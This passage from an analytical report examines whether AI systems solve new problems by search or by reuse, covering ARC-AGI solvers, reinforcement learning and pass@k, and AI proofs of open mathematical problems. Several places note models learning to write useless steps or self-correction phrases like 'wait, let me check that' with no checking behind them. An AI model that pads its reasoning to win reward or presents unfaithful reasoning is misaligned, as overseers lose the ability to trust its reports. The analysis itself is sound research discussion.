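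More practice of this kind doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh further trained the released version of NVARC's model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the average to 31.72%, and better use of the four chips raised it to 33.06%. They also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 different rules, checking that each puzzle ruled out the nearest competing rules and a set of simple shortcuts. No version trained on artificial puzzles beat the one trained on real puzzles alone. Despite their many rules, the artificial puzzles may have been too unlike the test. Their outputs had the same shape as their inputs in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

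The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline, but neither that article nor Faisal's explains how it works. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress in general, not for Chen's result specifically, so we can't tell how much, if at all, test-time training contributed to the jump from 24% to 91%. The winning solutions are open source, so if Chen's program does adapt its weights, anyone with the hardware can turn that off and measure how many points it loses.

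### Systems that inherit very little

Some researchers reduced the inherited knowledge instead of adding to it. CompressARC, the tiny network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu mentioned earlier, starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle. It is based on the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest full description of it.

Listing the colour of every cell in a 900-cell grid with ten possible colours takes about 2,990 bits. If a rule predicts all but five of the cells, we can store just the rule and five corrections. Each correction takes about 13 bits, ten for the position and three for the colour. The corrections take about 66 bits in total, so the rule saves space if its description takes fewer than about 2,900 bits. CompressARC uses gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to look for weights that make the combined length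 of the rule and corrections small. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card and scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters and keeps a draft answer and working notes in memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it revises the notes several times and then the draft. This improves the draft, but it relies on what the network learned in training about good revisions, not on a program that checks each draft. The model scores 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) took a similar network that scored 10% on the public puzzles and trained it further on the examples in the hidden puzzles. Under contest conditions, it scored 6.67%.

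A standard transformer can do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half on the public training puzzles and the examples from the puzzles it had to solve. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in this year's contest, a network with 76 million parameters trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than NVARC's much larger pretrained model averaged there.

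These results make it hard to argue that solving puzzles with new rules requires a large store of human writing, but they don't show that a solver can begin with nothing. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, also trained a network on ARC puzzles alone, but gave it assumptions from computer vision, such as that an object stays the same object when it moves or changes size. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The networks had to find new rules, but their designers or the other puzzles had already supplied most of the ideas in those rules.

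### A symbolic search and a neural network together

AlexNot, the evolutionary program search by Case and Danger described earlier, has no neural network, and all of its knowledge is in code that a person can read. It solves 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each. That costs about $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what NVARC's system cost. AlexNot shows that search with a little hand-written knowledge can find rules that early language models could not.

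AlexNot leaves nearly all of the twelve hours free, so Case and Danger ran it alongside NVARC's system. The two systems combined scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods do better together than either does alone.

The conclusion is plausible, but this score is weak evidence for it. The combined system scored 7.5 points above NVARC's winning 24.03%, but NVARC earned that score on the private puzzles, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. The released NVARC model averages 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles, so if Case and Danger used that version, AlexNot added about 2.6 points. A gain of that size from one run could be partly luck, since Nguyen and Trinh found that repeated runs of the same NVARC setup vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Their best run of an improved NVARC model reached 34.86% without a symbolic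 system.

The size of the gain also says something about overlap. If the two systems' successes were independent, at least one of them would solve

1 − (1 − 0.1333) × (1 − 0.2896) = 38.4%

of the puzzles. A score of 31.53% suggests that AlexNot mostly solved puzzles that NVARC's model could already do. There are other possible reasons for the shortfall. AlexNot may do worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones, and sharing two attempts between two systems means that each gives something up.

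Better evidence that the methods complement each other came in 2024, when Akyürek and colleagues combined their model with a system that writes programs. The score on the public validation puzzles rose from 53.0% to 61.9%, about the average human level. ARC Prize gave its top paper award that year to Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues, who also argued for combining program writing with direct prediction of the output grid. A program applies its rule exactly, and running it on the examples exposes many mistakes. A network works better for rules that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as completing a damaged picture.

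None of these pairs cleanly separates reuse from search. NVARC's half trains on every puzzle, and the program-writing half of the 2024 pair depends on a language model trained on a great deal of code. The combinations support a division of labour in which learned knowledge proposes candidates and a test rejects the bad ones.

### Language models that propose programs

Several contestants built that division of labour into a single system. The simplest version asks a language model for many Python programs and keeps those that reproduce every example. Jeremy Berman's version also evolves the programs by giving the model its better failed attempts and asking for improvements. He later replaced Python with instructions in English, as described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. A Python program always does the same thing and is easy to test. English can describe a rule that would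 take pages of code, but another call to a language model has to carry out the instructions, so a failure may come from either the rule or the model's execution of it.

More search of this kind can raise scores substantially. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions. The harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

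SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, also saves what the search finds. A language model writes and revises programs, then trains on the record of its own attempts so that it proposes better candidates in the next search. This is amortised search in a short cycle, in which reuse and search improve each other. It still needs a model that sometimes gets close to the right program. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that Trelis spent three months trying to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles, or two out of 120.

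By late 2026 open models had become much better at proposing programs. Nguyen and Trinh cut down Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a reasoning model, to fit the contest computer and gave it a tool for checking programs on the examples. It scored 56.67%. They also found that a program passing all the examples is usually, but not always, right on the test grid.

A latent program network searches over short lists of numbers that represent possible rules. One part of the network turns the examples into an initial list, and another part applies the rule it represents to a new grid. At test time, the weights stay fixed and the system adjusts only the list to reproduce the examples better. This search can be quick because it covers only rules the network has learned to represent, but it can't find a rule that no such list describes.

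### Is gradient descent on one problem a search?

Gradient descent changes the weights by repeating the step

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where ∇*L*(θ) is the slope of the loss and η is a small step size. To take the simplest possible case, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The next step takes it to 1.08, and it goes on approaching 3, where the loss is zero.

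There is a good case for calling this search. Weights trained on one puzzle work like a program that turns an input grid into an output grid. Each training step tests the current program on the examples and replaces it with a slightly better one. Chollet and colleagues accordingly class test-time training and evolutionary program search as two kinds of "refinement loop", the first working on weights and the second on code. It would also be odd to count reinforcement learning as search during training but not count a similar process aimed at a single problem. A developer can even use reinforcement learning on one unsolved problem. Each scored attempt is then a candidate solution and also changes how the model produces the next one.

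The case against calling gradient descent search is that it never compares candidates. In the example above, it computed which way was downhill and took a step, without trying *w* = 5 or checking whether some distant value would be better still. A tree search can abandon a line of play and return to one it had neglected, while gradient descent keeps only its current position, and if the loss has several valleys it usually ends up in one near where it started. For NVARC's model, that starting point came from millions of practice examples. Chollet and colleagues themselves describe CompressARC as working without any branching search.

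Both sides describe the same process correctly, and the starting point matters more than the label. CompressARC starts from random weights, so almost all its information about a puzzle's rule comes from testing and correcting on that puzzle, which is a local kind of search. A pretrained model that needs only a brief adjustment is closer to reuse. Most contest systems are somewhere between the two, and nearly all of them also compare several finished answers, which is search by any definition.

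There is less room for dispute about goals. The loss measures how well a model predicts coloured cells and doesn't depend on what would happen in the world if the model gave one answer instead of another. A system can therefore search this way without planning, just as a theorem-prover can.

The gains show that fixed weights were not enough for these systems on these puzzles. The natural explanation is that the puzzles often use rules missing from the training data, which is why the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) adopted test-time training. But the gains don't show that new rules require new weights. On the same contest hardware, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept its weights fixed during the test and scored almost 24 points more than Nguyen and Trinh's best average with NVARC's model. It did so by reasoning at length in text and checking programs, which let it adapt to each puzzle.

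## Reasoning models compared with models that answer directly

Reasoning at length in text is now the most common way for a model to adapt to a new problem without changing its weights. This text looks like search because it is full of attempts, doubts and corrections, but writing a long text can also help in ways that involve no search.

### How rewards for right answers produce long reasoning

Developers train a reasoning model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with tests. The training repeats four steps:

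1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.

In a common version of this method, step 3 gives each attempt the score

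*A* = (*r* − *m*) ÷ *s*,

where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43. The two right attempts each score +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58.

The formula doesn't reward length, so long attempts become common only if they are right more often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way directly from a base model. The model learned to spend more time on problems by re-evaluating its first approach. OpenAI described something similar for o1, its first reasoning model, in a statement quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). It said that a model trained on its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written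 by people.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a useless step in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. A model can therefore learn to write useless steps.

### Three things the extra text could add

The first is more serial computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there, as a person does in long division on paper.

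The text could also contain a search with backtracking. A model asked to measure 5 litres with jugs of 7 and 4 litres might fill the large jug first, find that this doesn't help, and start again with the small one. The text records which moves the model has already tried.

A third possibility is that the model recalls patterns of reasoning it learned in training. It may have read or practised many jug puzzles and learned to fill the other jug first when stuck.

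These can occur together, since a model may use a learned habit of backtracking to search. But extra serial computation helps whenever a known method has many steps, search helps when the solver doesn't know which method to use, and recalled patterns help only when the new problem resembles earlier ones.

### o3 and the two readings of its score

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results for a December 2024 preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

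| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

François Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, saw the result as a break with earlier language models. In his view, those models store millions of small programs learned from human writing and retrieve the one that fits the prompt. He thinks they fail on new puzzles because they can't combine these programs into a new one. He suggested that o3 does this by searching over chains of thought, each of which is in effect a program written in ordinary language, while a second model rates how promising the chains are. He compared this to AlphaZero's tree search,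 but said his account of how o3 works was speculation.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues for a simpler explanation in *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He says that o3 is one language model that writes one long chain of text, and that OpenAI ran it many times and took the most common answer. ARC Prize's token counts fit this well. Both rows of the table come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, a plausible length for a single chain, so the second setting produced more attempts rather than longer ones. Lambert had already argued that in o1 all the search happens during training, when reinforcement learning tries out many ways of reasoning and strengthens those that work.

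The token counts don't rule out a tree search, but they remove the main reason for assuming one, which was that no single chain could be long enough to account for the cost. Lambert's reading is the better supported of the two, but it still allows for search in two other places. Voting among 1,024 attempts, which raised the score by about 12 points, generates many candidates and keeps one. A chain of 56,000 tokens is also long enough for the model to try ideas and drop them.

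Chollet also thought o3 depended on human experts to label chains of thought, and so could not learn to reason by itself as AlphaZero had learned to play. That may have been true of o3, but the following month DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which had learned from checked answers without any labeled chains of thought.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which scored 53% at medium effort, was a different model and used less computing power per question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3's slowest answers were the most likely to be wrong. Because a model writes more on puzzles it finds hard, this result doesn't show that longer thinking caused the errors. Measuring the effect of length requires comparing shorter and longer reasoning on the same puzzles.

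### Counting attempts with pass@k

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. They collect *n* attempts at a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

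where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them miss both correct answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Pass@1 for the same model is 0.2. The researchers then average the result over all the problems.

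A model can have a higher pass@1 than another model but a lower pass@100. For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model would score 5% on average and the trained model 54%. With a hundred attempts, the base model would score over 99% and the trained model 60%.

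### Do base models already contain the solutions?

Real models show a milder version of this pattern. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 similar ones and on MATH500, an easier set.

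| Training steps | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the similar problems, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts slowly fell. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam, the base model solved 23 questions at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its base model could not, but failed to solve four that the base model could.

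Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models, and that training only made it easier to draw out. They also say that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. But in their own figures, three of the six training methods they compared finished slightly ahead of the base model on the 821 problems at 256 attempts. The lead was less than one percentage point, so "catch up" describes these runs better than "overtake".

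Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the questions that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the successful attempts at the hardest ones that remained. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge. The programming results are stronger evidence on this point, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

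Their most direct evidence about the reasoning itself is weaker. They measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's text and found it quite likely, but they tested only two problems, too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths.

The claim also needs a limit on the number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Strictly speaking, a base model can therefore already produce every proof that anyone will ever write, so the useful measure is how many attempts it takes to find one.

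A base model with 256 attempts and a verifier can be seen as a search system. Training makes the model produce many of the answers this search would have found on its first attempt. This is amortised search, much like AlphaGo Zero's. Without a verifier, the base model can't match the trained model because it has no way to select the right answer from its 256 attempts.

### Longer training, better metrics and a little teaching

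Critics have challenged almost every part of this result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@*k* gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. When an attempt counts only if its reasoning is also correct, the trained models do better than the base models at every value of *k*.

One of the solutions that Yue and colleagues print as a correct chain of thought supports this objection. The problem is to find how many residents of a town of 900 own all four of certain things. The base model adds up the numbers of owners and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. This may be a coincidence. The model may also have worked out the answer without the help of its written steps, or remembered it, since the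 exam took place before the model's release. Either way, the text is not a valid derivation, though a careful team of readers accepted it as one.

Other researchers argued that Yue and colleagues had not trained for long enough. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for many more steps on a wide range of tasks, and they reported that it extended what a model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The later model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it does not explain this imbalance.

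Results on some individual tasks differ considerably from that total. On a hard version of graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, ProRL raised accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the ProRL model and its starting model solved every problem. On three other tasks, including a one-dimensional relative of the ARC puzzles, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On counting animals' legs, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to 40% with 1,024. The starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so these figures show the effect of extra training on a reasoning model, not the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

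*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard training seldom teaches a model to solve new problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Each attempt then scores 0 in the formula above, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its reach.

To remedy this, they added a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

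Yue and colleagues and Wu, Xuan and colleagues both found that directly imitating a stronger model also widens the range of problems a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. On one benchmark of science and mathematics questions, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (41% against 36%), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). For these small models, copying a good teacher made more new problems solvable than searching did. Copying also worked best in the social learning tournament, as long as others supplied the discoveries.

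More recent work has not settled the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long training run after its base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19. It notes that 30 problems is a small sample and that the team did not test ProRL's recipe. *KARL* (2026), by contrast, reports that reinforcement learning helped agents that take many steps to answer a question. Their best score rose at every number of attempts, and they began to solve questions they had never solved before, possibly because an agent gets new information as it works and so depends less on what the base model would have written without it.

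### Checking and backtracking in the text

Reading a model's reasoning seems the obvious way to find out whether it searches. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5 that identifies a constraint its puzzle solution broke and proposes trying other arrangements. This counts as search, which requires only generating a candidate, testing it and generating another.

Reinforcement learning is not the only source of this self-correction. On the question about the 900 residents, the base model, which had no such training, twice reached an impossible result, wrote that it was impossible, and started again. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace self-correction to the base model, which could have learned it from human writing.

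Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes a model's final output but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the weights move in nearly a straight line during this training, and argues that this supports the view that training amplifies what is already there. That conclusion does not strictly follow, because a small, straight-line change in the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal.

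A model that writes words of self-correction may not be checking its work. When Lambert and his colleagues trained the model Tulu 3 for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. Because the reward covers the whole text, training can make a phrase more common if it often appears in successful attempts, whether or not any checking follows it.

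The length of a model's reasoning is also an unreliable sign of search. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens to solve the same puzzle. At least 137,000 of those were unnecessary for finding the answer, though some may have gone into verifying it. On Blocksworld, the length of o1-preview's reasoning did not track the amount of search required either. If models do search in text, they don't search in the orderly way a planning program does.

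### New combinations and new strategies

These studies mostly used ordinary exam questions, so we can learn little from them about new problems. A few experiments control what is new by building both the training and the test problems from known parts.

*OMEGA* (2025) tests three kinds of generalisation in mathematics, whose names are close to those of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems are harder examples of a familiar type. Compositional problems need two skills that the model has practised only separately. Transformative problems look familiar, but the usual method doesn't work, so the solver needs another. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on the separate skills, often to more than 69%. Most models that had learned both skills still failed when a problem needed them together, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in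 most settings.

That is clear evidence that this training didn't teach new strategies, and it fits Cai and colleagues' point, since a strategy the model never tries can never earn a reward. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because the models were small by today's standards and a larger model may already know strategies that are new to them.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills depends heavily on the training data. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. If a model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning taught it to handle chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the model made no progress, though it could do every part separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues,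 which found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs for training and then tested models on groups of three. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. So models can learn to combine skills, but they seem to need some practice at combining them as well as practice on each skill.

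One task in this group, Countdown, inherently calls for search. The solver must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 8 can make 12 as (8 − 5) × (7 − 3), or 2 as 8 − (3 × (7 − 5)). Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that trained models could handle more numbers than in training and produce arrangements of brackets they had never seen. They remained weak on arrangements like the second one, where the brackets nest towards the right. A likely reason is that a model writes from left to right. It has to write "8 −" before it has worked out what to subtract, so it must look ahead or be ready to go back.

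These findings suggest a way to reconcile the two sides of the pass@*k* dispute. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that when training makes single steps more reliable, it also creates long solutions that the base model effectively lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so the problem will almost certainly look unsolvable in a test with 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. The solution is effectively new even though the base model could already do each step. In this report's terms, the model has reached a new combination through better reuse, without searching when it answers.

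### Separating the three explanations

A higher score with longer reasoning shows that the model could not do all the work without writing out intermediate steps. It doesn't show whether the model used those steps to search for a solution or to follow a known procedure, because writing out steps would also raise scores on long division, which requires no search.

Comparing a base model with a reasoning model is often confused with comparing a reasoning model with its reasoning switched on and off. The second comparison keeps the weights the same, so it isolates the effect of the reasoning text, but only if switching reasoning off also stops the model from reasoning in its visible answer. That is in doubt for GPT-6 Astra's 96.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The first comparison changes both the training and the text, so base models' poor scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't show whether they lacked the training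 or the room to write out their reasoning.

An experiment with a set of mazes could separate the explanations better. The experimenter would run one model on each maze with reasoning on and off, and measure how the benefit of reasoning changes across the mazes.

| Change to the maze | If the text adds serial computation | If it holds a search | If it recalls learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer route with no junctions | Benefit grows | Little change | Little change |
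| More dead ends, same length of route | Little change | Benefit grows | Benefit grows only for familiar layouts |
| An unfamiliar rule of movement | Little change | Little change | Benefit shrinks |

If the benefit grows with the number of dead ends but shrinks under an unfamiliar rule, the model has probably learned a way of searching that works only in the kind of maze it was trained on.

A further test would be to stop the model halfway through its reasoning, delete every mention of the dead ends it has explored, and let it continue. If the model was using the text to keep track of a search, it should explore the same dead ends again. If the remarks about dead ends were only a learned style, deleting them should make no difference. Anyone can run this test on an open model, but only the developers can run it on the leading commercial models, whose full reasoning is hidden.

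## Open problems in mathematics and science

Open problems are the strongest available test of novelty, because nobody knows the route to a solution in advance, and a system that finds one can't have copied it unless it was already in print somewhere. Experimenters can't count the dead ends, though, as they can in a maze they built. Open problems are also poorly controlled, because each can have only one first solution, and whoever runs the attempt decides how much computing to use, how much help to give and whether to report a failure.

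Most of the proofs below are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This check shows whether a proof is correct but not whether its ideas are new. The best evidence about novelty comes from mathematicians who know the field.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and a public website tracks more than a thousand of them. The site lists a problem as open if its curator doesn't know of a solution, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems. According to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only retrieved solutions that other people had already published, though this was still useful.

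The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems that separates answers found in old papers from new proofs. He has described many of the early AI solutions as low-hanging fruit, problems that few people had seriously tried and that standard techniques could settle. These solutions show that reusing known methods can solve problems that have no existing answer to retrieve.

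Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a proof that an amateur named Price got from ChatGPT. Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question, which makes the proof a new combination. The model's write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant.

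The unit-distance problem, which was much more important, asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew how to get somewhat more with a cleverly scaled grid, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Quanta Magazine reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks.

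Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had missed the counterexample because they believed the conjecture, so few of them looked for one. If Wood is right, the model's advantage came partly from searching where few experts had.

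### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

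OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the search:

1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents ran on an unreleased model, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can blow up.
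3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that a fluid with no friction can blow up even without an outside force.
4. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
5. Different groups tried different approaches. Staff used another AI system to collect each group's best insights and passed them on to the others.
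6. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn it into Lean.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 13 million each. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would equal a century of work by one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars".

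This was large-scale search, and people took part by choosing which line of work to back and by spreading good ideas between groups, much as trade and travel spread ideas in Henrich's account of collective brains. Lean certified the finished proof, but for the first 88 hours the agents apparently had to judge their unfinished arguments by other means, such as checking one another's work and running code.

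The overall strategy was not new. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is well-behaved, but together they blow up. Their difficulty was that the force needed to drive all the layers at once was not smooth. A simpler sum has the same defect. Suppose layer *n* is the wave

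2⁻ⁿ sin(4ⁿ*x*).

Each wave is smooth, and the heights of the waves from *n* = 1 onwards add up to at most 1. But the steepest slope of wave *n* is 2ⁿ, which grows without limit, so the sum is too jagged to have a slope anywhere. Winning the prize required arranging the layers so that the force stayed smooth. The agents did this, which was a major achievement, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already shown which obstacle was left. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

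The credit dispute matters here because a leak would be a form of contamination. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had taken up the same strategy about a year earlier. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their progress, and Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that the company or its agents might have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

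Even if something leaked, it was not a finished proof of the same theorem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup for a frictionless fluid with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents proved it for a frictionless fluid without one and for a fluid with friction. But the rumour alone may have helped by suggesting that the problem was within reach. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

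### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI released several hundred more results on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems once each and solved roughly one in ten. The attempts did not use large numbers of agents, and each solved problem took about three hours of heavy computing on average. Not every result had a Lean proof, and one on the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, was withdrawn because of a sign error.

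One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations such as

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3 (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means that numbers wrap around after *p* − 1, as hours do on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture holds that, when *p* is large enough, even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If so, the best approximation methods known for many practical problems can't be improved much by any fast algorithm, unless all those problems turn out to be easy.

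Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the day of the release, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a longer way of writing a message that lets a few spot checks reveal whether it was written correctly. Three weeks later, after studying the proof with several colleagues, Moshkovitz described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test".

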